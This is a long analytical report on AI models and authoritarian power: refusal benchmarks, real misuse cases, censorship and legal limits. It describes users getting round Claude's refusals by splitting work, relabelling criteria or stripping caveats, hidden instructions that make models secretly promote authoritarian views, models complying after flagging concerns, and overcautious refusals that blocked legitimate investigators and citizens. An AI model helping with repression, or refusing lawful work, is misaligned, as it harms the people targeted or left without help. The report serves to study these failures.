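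A typical infantry officer had about a 2.5% chance of serving in the battalion if he had graduated at the top of his class and a 9% chance if he had graduated at the bottom. Serving there extended officers' army careers by an average of 16 months compared with similar colleagues, and they retired at higher ranks. New arrivals with poor academy records were also more likely to go to the department that carried out the kidnappings. Officers with better prospects had little reason to volunteer for exhausting, stigmatized work.

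The records don't show which officers asked to join and which ones the general staff chose, so the regime's preference for dependable but mediocre officers may explain part of the pattern. Career pressure also leaves much unexplained, since 91% of the officers at the very bottom never served in the battalion. But the junta didn't need most of them, because about one officer in 28 was enough to fill its most feared unit.

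Scharpf and Gläßel extended the work in a book published in February 2026, which uses data on 15,000 Argentine officers. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Banal but brutal* (2026), they found that officers with stalled careers either took on repressive work for the ruler or joined coups against him, so relying on ambition is risky for a ruler. According to the Hertie School, where Gläßel works, they explain how a leader can still exploit ambition by creating a "second ladder", a well-funded institution that is easy to join and shields its members from punishment for misconduct.

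Ideology still mattered, especially in Nazi Germany. DW's *Hitler's henchmen killed for promotions and recognition* (2026) describes Waldemar Klingelhöfer, an opera singer who joined Nazi intelligence in 1935 and later commanded a killing unit in the Soviet Union. Gläßel attributes his rise to career pressure, but that can't explain why he was available for such work. Klingelhöfer had joined an antisemitic association in 1920 and published a book about the supposed influence of Jews in Russia, and the Nazi leadership personally picked the commanders of such units.

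The respected statisticians and the failed cadets did different jobs, so their cases don't contradict each other. Able specialists with good prospects will design a register because the work is interesting and they never meet the people it will hurt. Torture repels most people who have an alternative, so it falls to those who don't. By dividing the work, a ruler can use both groups without asking the able specialists to torture anyone.

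Scharpf and Gläßel point out that poorly qualified secret police agents lack the skill to single out a regime's real enemies. If AI supplied some of that skill, a unit could keep its loyal but mediocre officers and get better at finding these enemies, without recruiting abler officers who might refuse orders or plot against the ruler.

### When refusal worked

Refusal was most likely to work when the ruler couldn't easily find someone else. A popular television channel was almost impossible to replace, which is why Montesinos paid so much for each one. Soviet psychiatrists were easy to replace, and so were American ones once the Pentagon turned to psychologists. How hard specialists are to replace depends on timing as well as training. Lentz was hard to replace in 1940, but by 1943 his registers were complete and the Germans no longer depended on his consent.

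Outside support also made a difference, mostly by making the abuses more damaging to those who continued them. Soviet psychiatrists lost their standing abroad because of the 1977 condemnation and the threat of expulsion. The American psychologists who objected to interrogation work were backed by a free press, though neither campaign succeeded quickly. Ivcher's supporters on the streets and in Washington couldn't get his channel back while Fujimori was in office, but they did make the government consider the consequences of silencing a broadcaster.

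People also usually needed safety or money to be able to refuse. Fuchs could write freely only after he had reached the West, and the owners of *El Comercio* could say no because they didn't need the money. Gluzman had neither safety nor savings, and he lost ten years as punishment for refusing. Few people can reasonably be expected to do the same, so a safeguard that depends on such refusals will usually fail.

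Leaking was easier than refusing openly and sometimes achieved more. Whoever took the tape from Montesinos's office did more damage than all the politicians who had turned down his money. The leak worked because an honest congressman and an independent channel were ready to use it.

Human conscience has therefore been an unreliable check on rulers, which weakens Forethought's argument. But rulers have gone to great lengths to keep specialists from talking or leaving, which suggests that they took the danger seriously. AI most directly threatens the leverage specialists get from having scarce skills, because a ruler has less need to give in to them if anyone can rent the same skills for a few dollars. It does less to prevent leaks, as long as the ruler still employs people who can carry a tape out of the building.

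## Will AI models refuse work that a conscientious specialist would refuse?

Specialists can obstruct a ruler by refusing to help, but AI that does whatever it is told removes that obstacle. Developers could restore it by training models to decline work that helps someone seize or entrench illegitimate power. Just as a soldier may refuse to fire on a peaceful crowd and an election official may refuse to change a vote count, a model trained this way would decline to plan the crackdown or write the software that changes the count.

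Leading developers have put versions of this idea into the rules they publish for their models. According to Martorell and colleagues, Anthropic says in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, that models shouldn't help concentrate power illegitimately. OpenAI says in its equivalent document, the Model Spec, that its models shouldn't erode civic participation.

Neither rule is easy to apply. Suppose ministers ask a model to draft a decree postponing an election after an earthquake. Whether the delay is legitimate depends partly on whether the constitution allows it, whether a court can review it and whether the ministers are telling the truth about the damage. Whether it erodes civic participation depends partly on whether people could have voted safely on the original date and when they will vote instead. An official in the capital could find out most of this, but the model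 may have only the ministers' account. Checking the law isn't enough, because a ruler who controls parliament can make almost any delay legal.

### Plain requests and disguised ones

In *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026), the political scientist Andrew Hall tested how five AI models respond to authoritarian requests. His 138 scenarios, based on the methods of past authoritarian rulers, included building a mass surveillance system, spreading disinformation and searching a company's user data for its critics. Some requests were blunt, while others used euphemisms, stretched over several turns of conversation or came inside documents. At the hardest of the six difficulty levels, the request was for a routine software change. AI models scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as resistance. Hall rotated these judges so that no model scored its own answers, but he hadn't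 yet compared their scores with human ratings.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every blunt request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. For example, GPT-5.4 declined to build a facial recognition system for disrupting protests and identifying their organisers, while Grok 4 designed a court reform that would end judges' independence but appear to modernise the courts.

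The differences almost disappeared when the request concerned code. Hall set up software projects whose files would make their repressive purpose plain to any engineer who opened them, then asked for ordinary maintenance. All five models did the work nearly every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database, and Opus 4.6 added activity logs to a system that gave worse answers to a company's critics.

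Hall concludes that the models couldn't evaluate the systems they were helping to build, but that may be only part of the explanation. In one case Opus 4.6 raised a "significant concern" about the code and did the job anyway, so it had apparently recognised the problem without treating it as a reason to stop. Training a model to read the surrounding files would help it evaluate the system, but wouldn't teach it to refuse when it finds a problem.

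Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, later reported that Anthropic was using his test to train and evaluate its models, and that Opus 4.8 did better on it than earlier models. This is encouraging, but training on the test makes high scores harder to interpret, because a model can learn a set of scenarios without becoming more careful in general. Hall therefore wants to keep new scenarios secret from developers.

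By July the public leaderboard used 103 scenarios that Hall had held back. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* copied the results for 20 models. Claude Fable 5 resisted 94 of the 103 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol 88, Gemini 3.1 Pro 55, DeepSeek V4 Pro 12 and Llama 4 Maverick none. Fable 5 also resisted 22 of 24 scenarios in which a harmful purpose emerged over several coding requests, which suggests that the best models have become much better at the kind of task they failed in March. The article's breakdown by type of request is less reliable than its totals, because it lists Llama 4 Maverick as refusing every direct request, which can't be right if the model's total was zero.

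Live in the Future argues that training a model to refuse a dictator also makes it useless for honest work. The leaderboard can't show that, because it measures only responses to authoritarian requests. A model that refuses 91% of those requests might still help with nearly everything else.

### Who asks, and who would lose power

PowerBench, which Martorell and colleagues published in October 2026, tests whether a model's help depends on who asks and whom the request affects. Its 576 requests are all for help in shifting power, but none mentions illegal means, and many concern everyday ambitions such as a promotion or a business licence. The researchers gave the requests to 12 American and 12 Chinese models and used another AI model to judge whether each answer gave any significant help.

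The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user would gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of those in which somebody else would lose power but the user would gain none, and 23.6% of those in which the user would take power from somebody else. The order was the same for every model. Among requests to take power from others, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the loser was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society.

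A conscientious adviser would probably make the same distinctions. The low overall refusal rates aren't evidence of complicity either, since an adviser would have no reason to turn away most of these people. Models also refused 20.3% of the test's 192 requests that shifted no power but that a cautious assistant might decline, such as one for dark fiction. Models that refused a lot in one category tended to refuse a lot in the others, so some refusals that look like political conscience may be due to general caution.

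For entrenchment, it matters most whether models are warier of people who already dominate. A president can do far more than a challenger with the same help, even if treating them almost alike may seem fair. The evidence that models are warier is weak. Across all the power-shifting requests combined, the odds of refusal rose by about a third at each step from newcomer to established to dominant user, but the effect wasn't detectable within any single type of request.

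Models were slightly more willing to help take power away from the American side than from the Chinese side, whichever country had developed them, but refusal rates for the two sides never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points. Models refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent, and for power-shifting requests the odds of refusal roughly doubled. This could hinder a ruler who delegated his planning to AI systems that asked other models for help.

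Martorell and colleagues tested only a model's first answer, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check on eight models, reasoning made refusal less common. Models that reason may realise that an alarming request is harmless, or they may find excuses to help, and we can't tell which from the refusal rate alone.

### Hidden instructions and state propaganda

A ruler's ministry can run its own service on top of a commercial model instead of using somebody else's chatbot, and it can give the model standing instructions that users never see. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, tested how such instructions affect 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States. The models responded to statements from 15 psychological questionnaires, chose how to act in 120 invented situations and completed 1,000 realistic writing tasks on political issues.

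With no special instruction, the models endorsed authoritarian views in at most about 8% of the realistic tasks. When the researchers added an instruction to promote such views secretly, 15 of the 17 models became more authoritarian, most of them by a large margin. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused outright, and the Russian model YandexGPT 5 answered much as before, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. A model's country of origin didn't predict how authoritarian it was.

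*AuAu* measures the opinions a model expresses, not the jobs it will do, and a model that praises obedience might still refuse to compile an arrest list. Models' multiple-choice answers to the questionnaires barely correlated even with what they wrote in the realistic tasks. A developer therefore can't show that its model is safe from misuse by giving it a questionnaire about democracy.

Writing propaganda is closer to a job that a ruler would give a press officer. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) collect claims for *InfoOps Bench* from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media and from accounts linked to those governments. Each week they choose 50 that would do serious harm if many people believed them, then ask 17 models to turn each claim into a social media post. They use four versions of the request, ranging from a bare instruction to one that casts the model as a news influencer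 or campaigner, and never tell the model where the claim came from. A model passes if it refuses, leaves out the claim or removes most of what makes it harmful.

In July 2026, pass rates ranged from 9.3% for Ministral 14B, made by the French company Mistral, to 91.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Mistral's three models often made claims worse by adding invented details, which appeared in more than 60% of their answers. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote every post it was asked for but removed most of the harm from 35% of them. Officials have long dealt with bad orders the same way, by carrying out a milder version.

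A model can also score well by avoiding politics altogether. To check for this, Quelle and colleagues asked the models for posts about 50 harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and about 50 well-documented claims critical of China, such as the mass detention of Uyghurs. The table shows how often five of the models wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

| Model | Harmful state claims | Harmless facts | Facts critical of China |
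|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 72% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

An ideal model would have a low figure in the first column and high figures in the other two. Claude Sonnet 5 distinguishes well between harmful and harmless claims but still leaves more than a quarter of the harmless posts undelivered. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, distinguishes between them equally well but is about as unlikely to publicise the detention of Uyghurs as to spread a state's propaganda. Part of its 90% score on Hall's July leaderboard may therefore come from avoiding sensitive politics.

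None of these tests gave the same requests to human officials, so they show which models refuse more than others, but not whether a model refuses more than the person it might replace. The historical record suggests that officials often comply with requests that a conscientious person would refuse.

### What Claude refused in real operations

People taking part in a real operation have a goal and can try again after a refusal. The cases Anthropic published in September 2026 show Claude refusing the most openly abusive requests while doing much of the related work. In the Central African Republic, it refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them. The user then attributed the material to anonymous sources. In the operation against Uyghurs in Syria, it declined requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake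 personas, but helped to profile and approach possible informants.

Similarly, Claude refused the two Iranian surveillance units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. Software that harvests people's identities can hurt many more people than a single profile can, so the refusals protected the public least where AI was taking over the engineers' work.

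Another Iranian user was developing spyware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten obviously malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the work was split into smaller tasks. In China, a user with police links got around a refusal to write a report on suppressing unrest, and another operation got help over many sessions without any refusal.

Sometimes Claude identified the problem and the user removed the warning. The manager who scored radio journalists in the Central African Republic on political loyalty gave the criteria neutral names after Claude pointed out their political slant. In one of the Russian state media cases, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. A human sub-editor might have given in too, but she would have remembered the exchange and could have told a colleague.

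These cases can't show how often Claude refuses, because people who gave up after one refusal are unlikely to appear in them. They do show that people often negotiate after a refusal. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from controlled tests. Models that refused the most requests at first weren't necessarily the hardest to persuade, though the paper describes these results as preliminary.

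### Why ordinary-looking tasks are hard to judge

Mali's phone-surveillance platform shows that a small piece of work can be decisive. The consultant asked for the warrant requirement to be removed from the component that writes dossiers, and the finished software left that control switched off by default. This can be a very short edit to the code, but it matters because of Malian law, the intelligence service that would use the platform, and what happens to the people the platform finds.

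The same skills also serve lawful purposes. A phone company may match voices to catch fraudsters, and an electoral commission has to combine population records to keep its register accurate. A government engineer can usually tell whether her project serves a lawful purpose, because she knows her minister, reads the newspapers and remembers what she built last month. A model is often given only one task and a description written by the person who wants it done.

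Developers also face a version of the dilemma that Anastasopoulos and Lian described for the police. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 100,000 requests for work on government databases serve repression. A model that refuses 90 of them and 1% of the others will refuse about 1,000 honest requests, so only about one in 12 of its refusals will be justified. If customers complain about the unjustified refusals, the developer has a strong reason to make the model less strict.

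Such mistakes can hinder legitimate work. In July 2026, according to Live in the Future, the AI company Hugging Face sent attack data to leading commercial models while investigating a break-in. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish the investigators from the attackers. The company used the less restrictive GLM 5.2 instead.

Short of refusing, a model could ask who may use a database and under what authority, or do the work but keep the warrant check. A dishonest user can lie, but the lie creates a record that the developer's investigators might find. The investigators can also look across many sessions and accounts. Anthropic says it found most of its influence cases through its own investigations and detection systems, and others through tips from OpenAI and from the researchers at All Eyes on Wagner. So the company's staff now do part of the work of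 noticing suspicious patterns, which colleagues in a ministry might once have done.

### Whether refusals would restrain a ruler

People who want models to refuse argue that when one official with AI does the work of ten, the model may be the only other participant that could refuse. A refusal built into a model also applies to every copy, so it is more consistent than refusals by individual people.

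Because every copy of a model behaves the same way, every copy also repeats the same mistakes. A model's refusal is also weaker than a person's, because an official who refuses may leak the order, warn the victims or testify years later, whereas a chatbot normally just ends its answer. The people with the most control over a model can also remove its refusals, and Free Systems accepts that the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to bypass its guardrails. Refusal is therefore most useful against mid-level users, such as a provincial police unit or a contractor, and least useful against someone who can order the model retrained or give it a secret loyalty.

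Critics object that a private company should not decide which acts of government are legitimate. In Hall's account of their case, which he accepts only in part, a request to improve "citizen engagement scoring" might be honest administration or the beginning of a social credit system, and elected officials should judge which it is, rather than engineers in San Francisco. When Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

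That objection is weak for flagrant abuses. A company that helps to falsify an election has also made a political decision, and a government's democratic mandate doesn't cover cancelling the next vote. The objection is strong for disputed policies, where companies have less justification for refusing work that courts have approved and opponents can challenge openly. Hall answers that models should be able to recognise what they are building, while laws, contracts and democratic institutions determine what they do about it. But relying on those institutions is unreliable when a ruler is entrenching himself, because he will be trying to control them.

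Others doubt that refusal achieves anything while compliant models are available. A ruler needs only one that is good enough, so refusal would work only if every capable supplier refused him. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick resisted few or none of Hall's requests in July. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain to comply. Mali's intelligence service and the Chinese teams that OpenAI described already work mostly with local models.

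But the Malian consultant and the Iranian units still turned to Claude for difficult engineering, even though Anthropic blocks access from Iran. They presumably thought it was better than the alternatives or easier to use. If Claude had refused, they would have had to work more slowly, accept worse software or find programmers, any of whom might have told others about the work. That delay matters less the closer open models come to the best closed ones. A refusal can hold up a determined state long enough for a court case or an election campaign, but it can't keep a capability from that state indefinitely.

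### When refusals protect the ruler

A model can also refuse people it should help. *Blind Refusal* (2026) examines models that decline to help users get round unjust or illegitimate rules. In one scenario, a journalist working under authoritarian censorship asks two chatbots for help in identical words, and only one gives useful advice. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal*, a commentary by the same researchers, compares such refusals with Hall's results. Models seem inclined to carry out authoritarian directives but reluctant to help people resist them. A model that treats every official rule as binding would worsen that imbalance.

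Refusals to criticize governments follow a similar pattern. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for material critical of governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries that punish such criticism and 14% of requests about five that don't, according to the Board's *An Export We Don’t Want*. The testers used an internet address in Australia and infrastructure mainly in the United States, so the restrictive countries' laws did not obviously apply to the answers. The Board's full study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), recommends that developers build human rights analysis into how they train and evaluate models.

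The board doesn't claim that anyone intended this, but a user in Australia loses the help whatever the cause. Models may have learned from text in which criticism of those rulers is rare, or they may treat a subject as dangerous because people go to prison for discussing it.

China openly requires AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refused substantially more often than models from elsewhere. This could be because Chinese developers are more cautious about everything, so Liu and colleagues designed tests to distinguish general caution from censorship.

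They first adapted 96 of Hall's requests, 12 in each of eight categories: election manipulation, press censorship, military coups, surveillance, suppression of opponents, personality cults, the erosion of democracy and ethnic persecution. They matched 58 of these with equally harmful non-political requests, and compared four Chinese models with four American ones. The Chinese models' refusal rate minus the American models' was 18.4 percentage points higher for the political requests than for the non-political ones. With so few models, that could easily be chance, since about 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four would have produced a gap at least as large. Leaving out two of the American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, made the gap disappear.

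A second experiment gave much clearer results. Researchers wrote 216 requests in the voice of ordinary citizens seeking help with lawful, peaceful political activity. The wording stayed the same, but the setting was a Chinese, American or invented city. Some requests were for help expressing an opinion and others for help organising people, either for or against the government. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. Organising increased refusals more than criticism did, and the models were more likely to refuse even when asked to help organise a peaceful rally supporting the government.

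Earlier researchers found a similar pattern in Chinese internet censorship, which often tolerated complaints but removed posts that could help people organise. The models were less selective than human censors and also refused some requests that only criticised the government, even though they could distinguish criticism from organising when asked to classify requests. The experiment can't show whether regulation, training data or company policy caused the refusals, but any of these would leave a citizen without help on a petition.

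A high refusal rate on a test like Hall's doesn't show that a model protects people from their rulers. A model that refused every political request would get a perfect score, but it would give a petitioner no help and would barely hinder a ministry with enough staff to do the work itself. Developers can detect refusals that don't protect people by making the same request about different countries, as Liu and colleagues did, and by including requests from people who are resisting abuse. These refusals are harder to correct for a company whose own government requires them.

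## Who should set the limits, and which limits would hold

A model's refusal does little to stop a ruler who can retrain the model or switch to another. Companies, professions, lawmakers and separate parts of a government can also set limits. The value of each limit depends on whom it binds, who enforces it, whether the ruler can remove it and the evidence that it works. The main weakness of most limits is that the ruler can remove them, since a ruler who is getting rid of judges and editors can usually get rid of an auditor too.

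### What companies can enforce

An AI company's usage policy lists what customers may not do, and the company's staff close the accounts of people who break it. A foreign ruler can't change the policy, but his officials can open new accounts, switch to open models or, as in Mali, have a working platform of their own before the company bans them.

Governments that buy AI openly may get less supervision than an ordinary subscriber. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude: its training, safeguards that detect harmful use and sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for American national security agencies, monitoring software scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't intervene.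 The policy for defence work is a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. An intelligence agency has good reason to keep its secret queries from a supplier, but this means that the investigators who caught a consultant in Bamako couldn't have caught an American official doing the same thing with Claude Gov.

In October 2026, Pundyk and colleagues called on leading AI companies to help stop repressive governments from using American technology against critics abroad. Their proposals cover disclosure, detection, notifying victims and preserving evidence.

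Notification could help victims most directly. Someone who learns that a security service has a file on her can change her phone, warn her relatives or stay away from a meeting. WhatsApp provided a precedent in 2019, when it told about 1,400 users that somebody had targeted them with spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. It also sued NSO, and an American court eventually ordered the company to stop targeting WhatsApp's users.

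WhatsApp could reach those people because the attack had come through their own accounts. An AI company may have only a name that a hostile user typed, so it would first have to find the person and confirm their identity. A warning could also do harm. If a company had tried to contact the ten private citizens named for "control" in a Chinese police student's document, the police might have read the message first.

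Keeping a banned user's chats as evidence also creates a store of personal data that a government could demand, but deleting them destroys material that a prosecutor or a victim's lawyer might need. Disclosing misuse is easier. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish cases, though they choose which ones. Regular figures on how many state-linked accounts they ban would give outsiders a better idea of how common such misuse is. Unless a law requires these steps, companies can choose not to take them.

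### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, showed how well contractual limits hold when the customer is a powerful government. The district court's order sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

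On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors they could not do any business with the company. In early March the department formally applied the label under two different laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in a California district court and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the appeals court's ruling.

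| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
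| Result | Label set aside | Label upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found almost no support for the claim that Anthropic was dangerous. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by an official, Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the department has it. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" on a new contract. Judge Lin also struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors and blocked agencies from carrying out the president's order.

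The D.C. Circuit's majority didn't accuse Anthropic of bad intentions either. It held that the broader 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The department would need new versions of Claude, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic shapes each new version through training, so it would keep some influence over how the department's AI behaved.

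That label is still in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, litigation database entry). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

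### Who should decide what is acceptable

The case for the government rests partly on accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can tighten the law on surveillance, but neither can remove Amodei. A company with different politics might refuse to serve a government that most readers would approve of. The military also needs to know that its tools will work. Michael said Anthropic had told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits, which no commander would want to do in a battle. Lawfare also describes a worry that Anthropic had built undisclosed guardrails into its products. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

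The case for letting the supplier set the limits is that "lawful" rules out less than it seems to. Amodei told the department that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) gives the example of large commercial datasets, which federal agencies can legally buy. If someone has once used a social media account to claim a shop discount or log in to a delivery service, the data may tie that account to a name and perhaps a home address. An agency could identify thousands of protesters this way without a warrant. The "all lawful uses" clause would permit this, although most people would call it mass surveillance. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was more technical. He said that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for them.

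These positions conflict less than the politicians imply. Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Judge Lin agreed that the department may choose any supplier. If it switches suppliers, elected officials still decide what the military does, and no company has to do work it considers wrong. If Congress thinks suppliers should not be allowed to refuse, it can pass a law after a public debate. The argument for punishing a supplier that refuses is much weaker. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

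A supplier's refusal does little to restrain a government that can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October and had expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a South Korean news report citing the BBC. The Pentagon missed its original deadline of late August because Claude was part of so many systems. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that the technology chief of Palantir, a large military contractor, said the change had no operational impact, though Palantir has an interest in reassuring its customer. At worst, the refusal inconvenienced the Pentagon for about seven months.

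The rulings also give companies a reason to avoid effective limits. Anthropic's lack of control over deployed models helped it in California, where it showed that the company couldn't sabotage them. But it also means that the company couldn't have enforced its two limits. Forethought recommends terms of service that the technology enforces, because a leader can't remove these on his own. Yet a model that stopped working when somebody used it for mass surveillance would fit the D.C. Circuit's idea of a supply chain risk better than a written promise does, so under that reading the companies with the most effective limits run the greatest legal risk.

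### Professional codes

A profession's rules, unlike a company's policy, bind its members wherever they work. Psychologists have the strictest rules. In 2015 the American Psychological Association banned its members from taking part in national security interrogations, and under its ethics code neither the law nor an employer's orders can justify violating human rights. The most the association can do is expel a member. State boards can take away a psychologist's licence, and with it his living, but they haven't often used this power against people who worked for the security services. In 2011 the Texas board dismissed a complaint against James Mitchell, one of the two designers of the CIA's interrogation programme.

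The United Nations' Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics require statistical agencies to keep data about individuals confidential and use it only for statistics. If Jacob Lentz had followed that rule, he could not have built his register of Jews. But there is no penalty for breaking the principles, and the government that may want to break them appoints the head of the statistics office. Statisticians may also be punished for following professional standards. Greece's former chief statistician, Andreas Georgiou, reported his country's true budget deficit to the European Union. In 2017 a Greek court convicted him of breach of duty because he hadn't first asked his agency's board.

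In its code of ethics, the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society for computer scientists, tells its members to avoid harm and to report risks, if necessary by blowing the whistle. Few programmers would lose anything by ignoring this, because they don't need to belong to the society or hold a licence. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. The code may not influence those who read it either. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software work. Participants told to consider the code made much the same decisions as those who never saw it.

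Most intelligence analysts and political advisers are unlicensed, so they can't be disciplined by losing a licence. AI widens this gap in enforcement by moving work from people a profession can discipline to people it can't. The user who profiled Uyghur fighters in Syria was doing a psychologist's job, but no licensing board would have known about him. Developers could close part of the gap by training models to follow the rules of the profession whose work they are doing. A model asked to plan an interrogation would then apply the psychologists' ban, though this would again depend on the model refusing.

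A professional code at least gives someone who objects a reason that colleagues will recognise. This matters most in a country where courts and newspapers still work, and least in an established dictatorship, where the government usually controls the professional associations.

### Laws

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest legal bans. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that:

- score people on their social behaviour and treat them badly as a result without good reason
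- predict that someone will commit a crime solely from his personality or profile
- infer political opinions or religion from biometric data, such as a face
- build facial recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.

The EU's AI Act bans live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. A company that breaks any of the Act's bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

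The Act doesn't apply to systems that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Limits on an intelligence service that wanted to profile the opposition would therefore have to come from national law. The exemption is defensible because EU countries never gave the Union responsibility for their national security. But rulers who want to watch their critics usually call them a threat to national security. The exemption doesn't cover ordinary policing, so a system that the police also use has to comply, at least in law.

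National authorities do most of the enforcing, and each country decides how far it will fine its own public bodies. Hungary showed how this can fail. In March 2025 its parliament, where Viktor Orbán's party had a large majority, passed a law that let the authorities ban Pride marches and let the police identify attendees with facial recognition. Critics argued that this broke the AI Act, whose relevant provisions had taken effect only a few weeks earlier. No European authority stopped the Hungarian government before the Budapest march in June. Tens of thousands of people marched anyway, too many for the police to treat as isolated offenders.

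Export controls have the advantage that the ruler buying the technology can't repeal them, because they bind the seller and the seller's government enforces them. They don't restrain the government that imposes them. EU rules require a licence to export certain surveillance equipment, and national authorities can extend this to other surveillance products that might be used for internal repression. In 2019 the United States restricted American sales to Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies because of their part in the repression of Uyghurs. Hikvision nevertheless remained one of the world's largest camera makers, and African governments went on buying Chinese systems. Controls work better on advanced chips, which few companies can make, than on open-weight models, which anyone can copy in minutes.

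The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbid developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. A president can't repeal a state law, though Congress could override it.

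The protection, however, covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. Their report generally has to concern a danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, unless the company has broken SB 53 itself. An engineer who learned that her employer was helping a ministry to track journalists probably couldn't meet that test. One who found a secret loyalty in a military model might, if she could show how it would lead to deaths. SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who goes to the press, although a broadcast did more than any official complaint to bring down Fujimori. From 2027, the attorney general has to publish yearly figures on employees' reports, which will give the first evidence of whether people use the law.

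### Dividing control of government AI

Forethought proposes safeguards that would stop any one person from controlling too much of a state's AI. They are meant for democracies, because a dictator has no reason to adopt them.

| Safeguard | Whom it binds | Who would enforce it | How a ruler might remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers of military AI | Procurement officials | Legislature and auditors | Drop or punish suppliers that resist |
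| Oversight by the legislature | Ministries and AI developers | Committees with technical staff | Use a loyal majority, or withhold information |
| Audits for secret loyalties | AI developers | Independent experts | Deny them access on security grounds |
| Access to the strongest AI for several institutions | AI developers and the executive | Contracts or legislation | Cancel the contracts |
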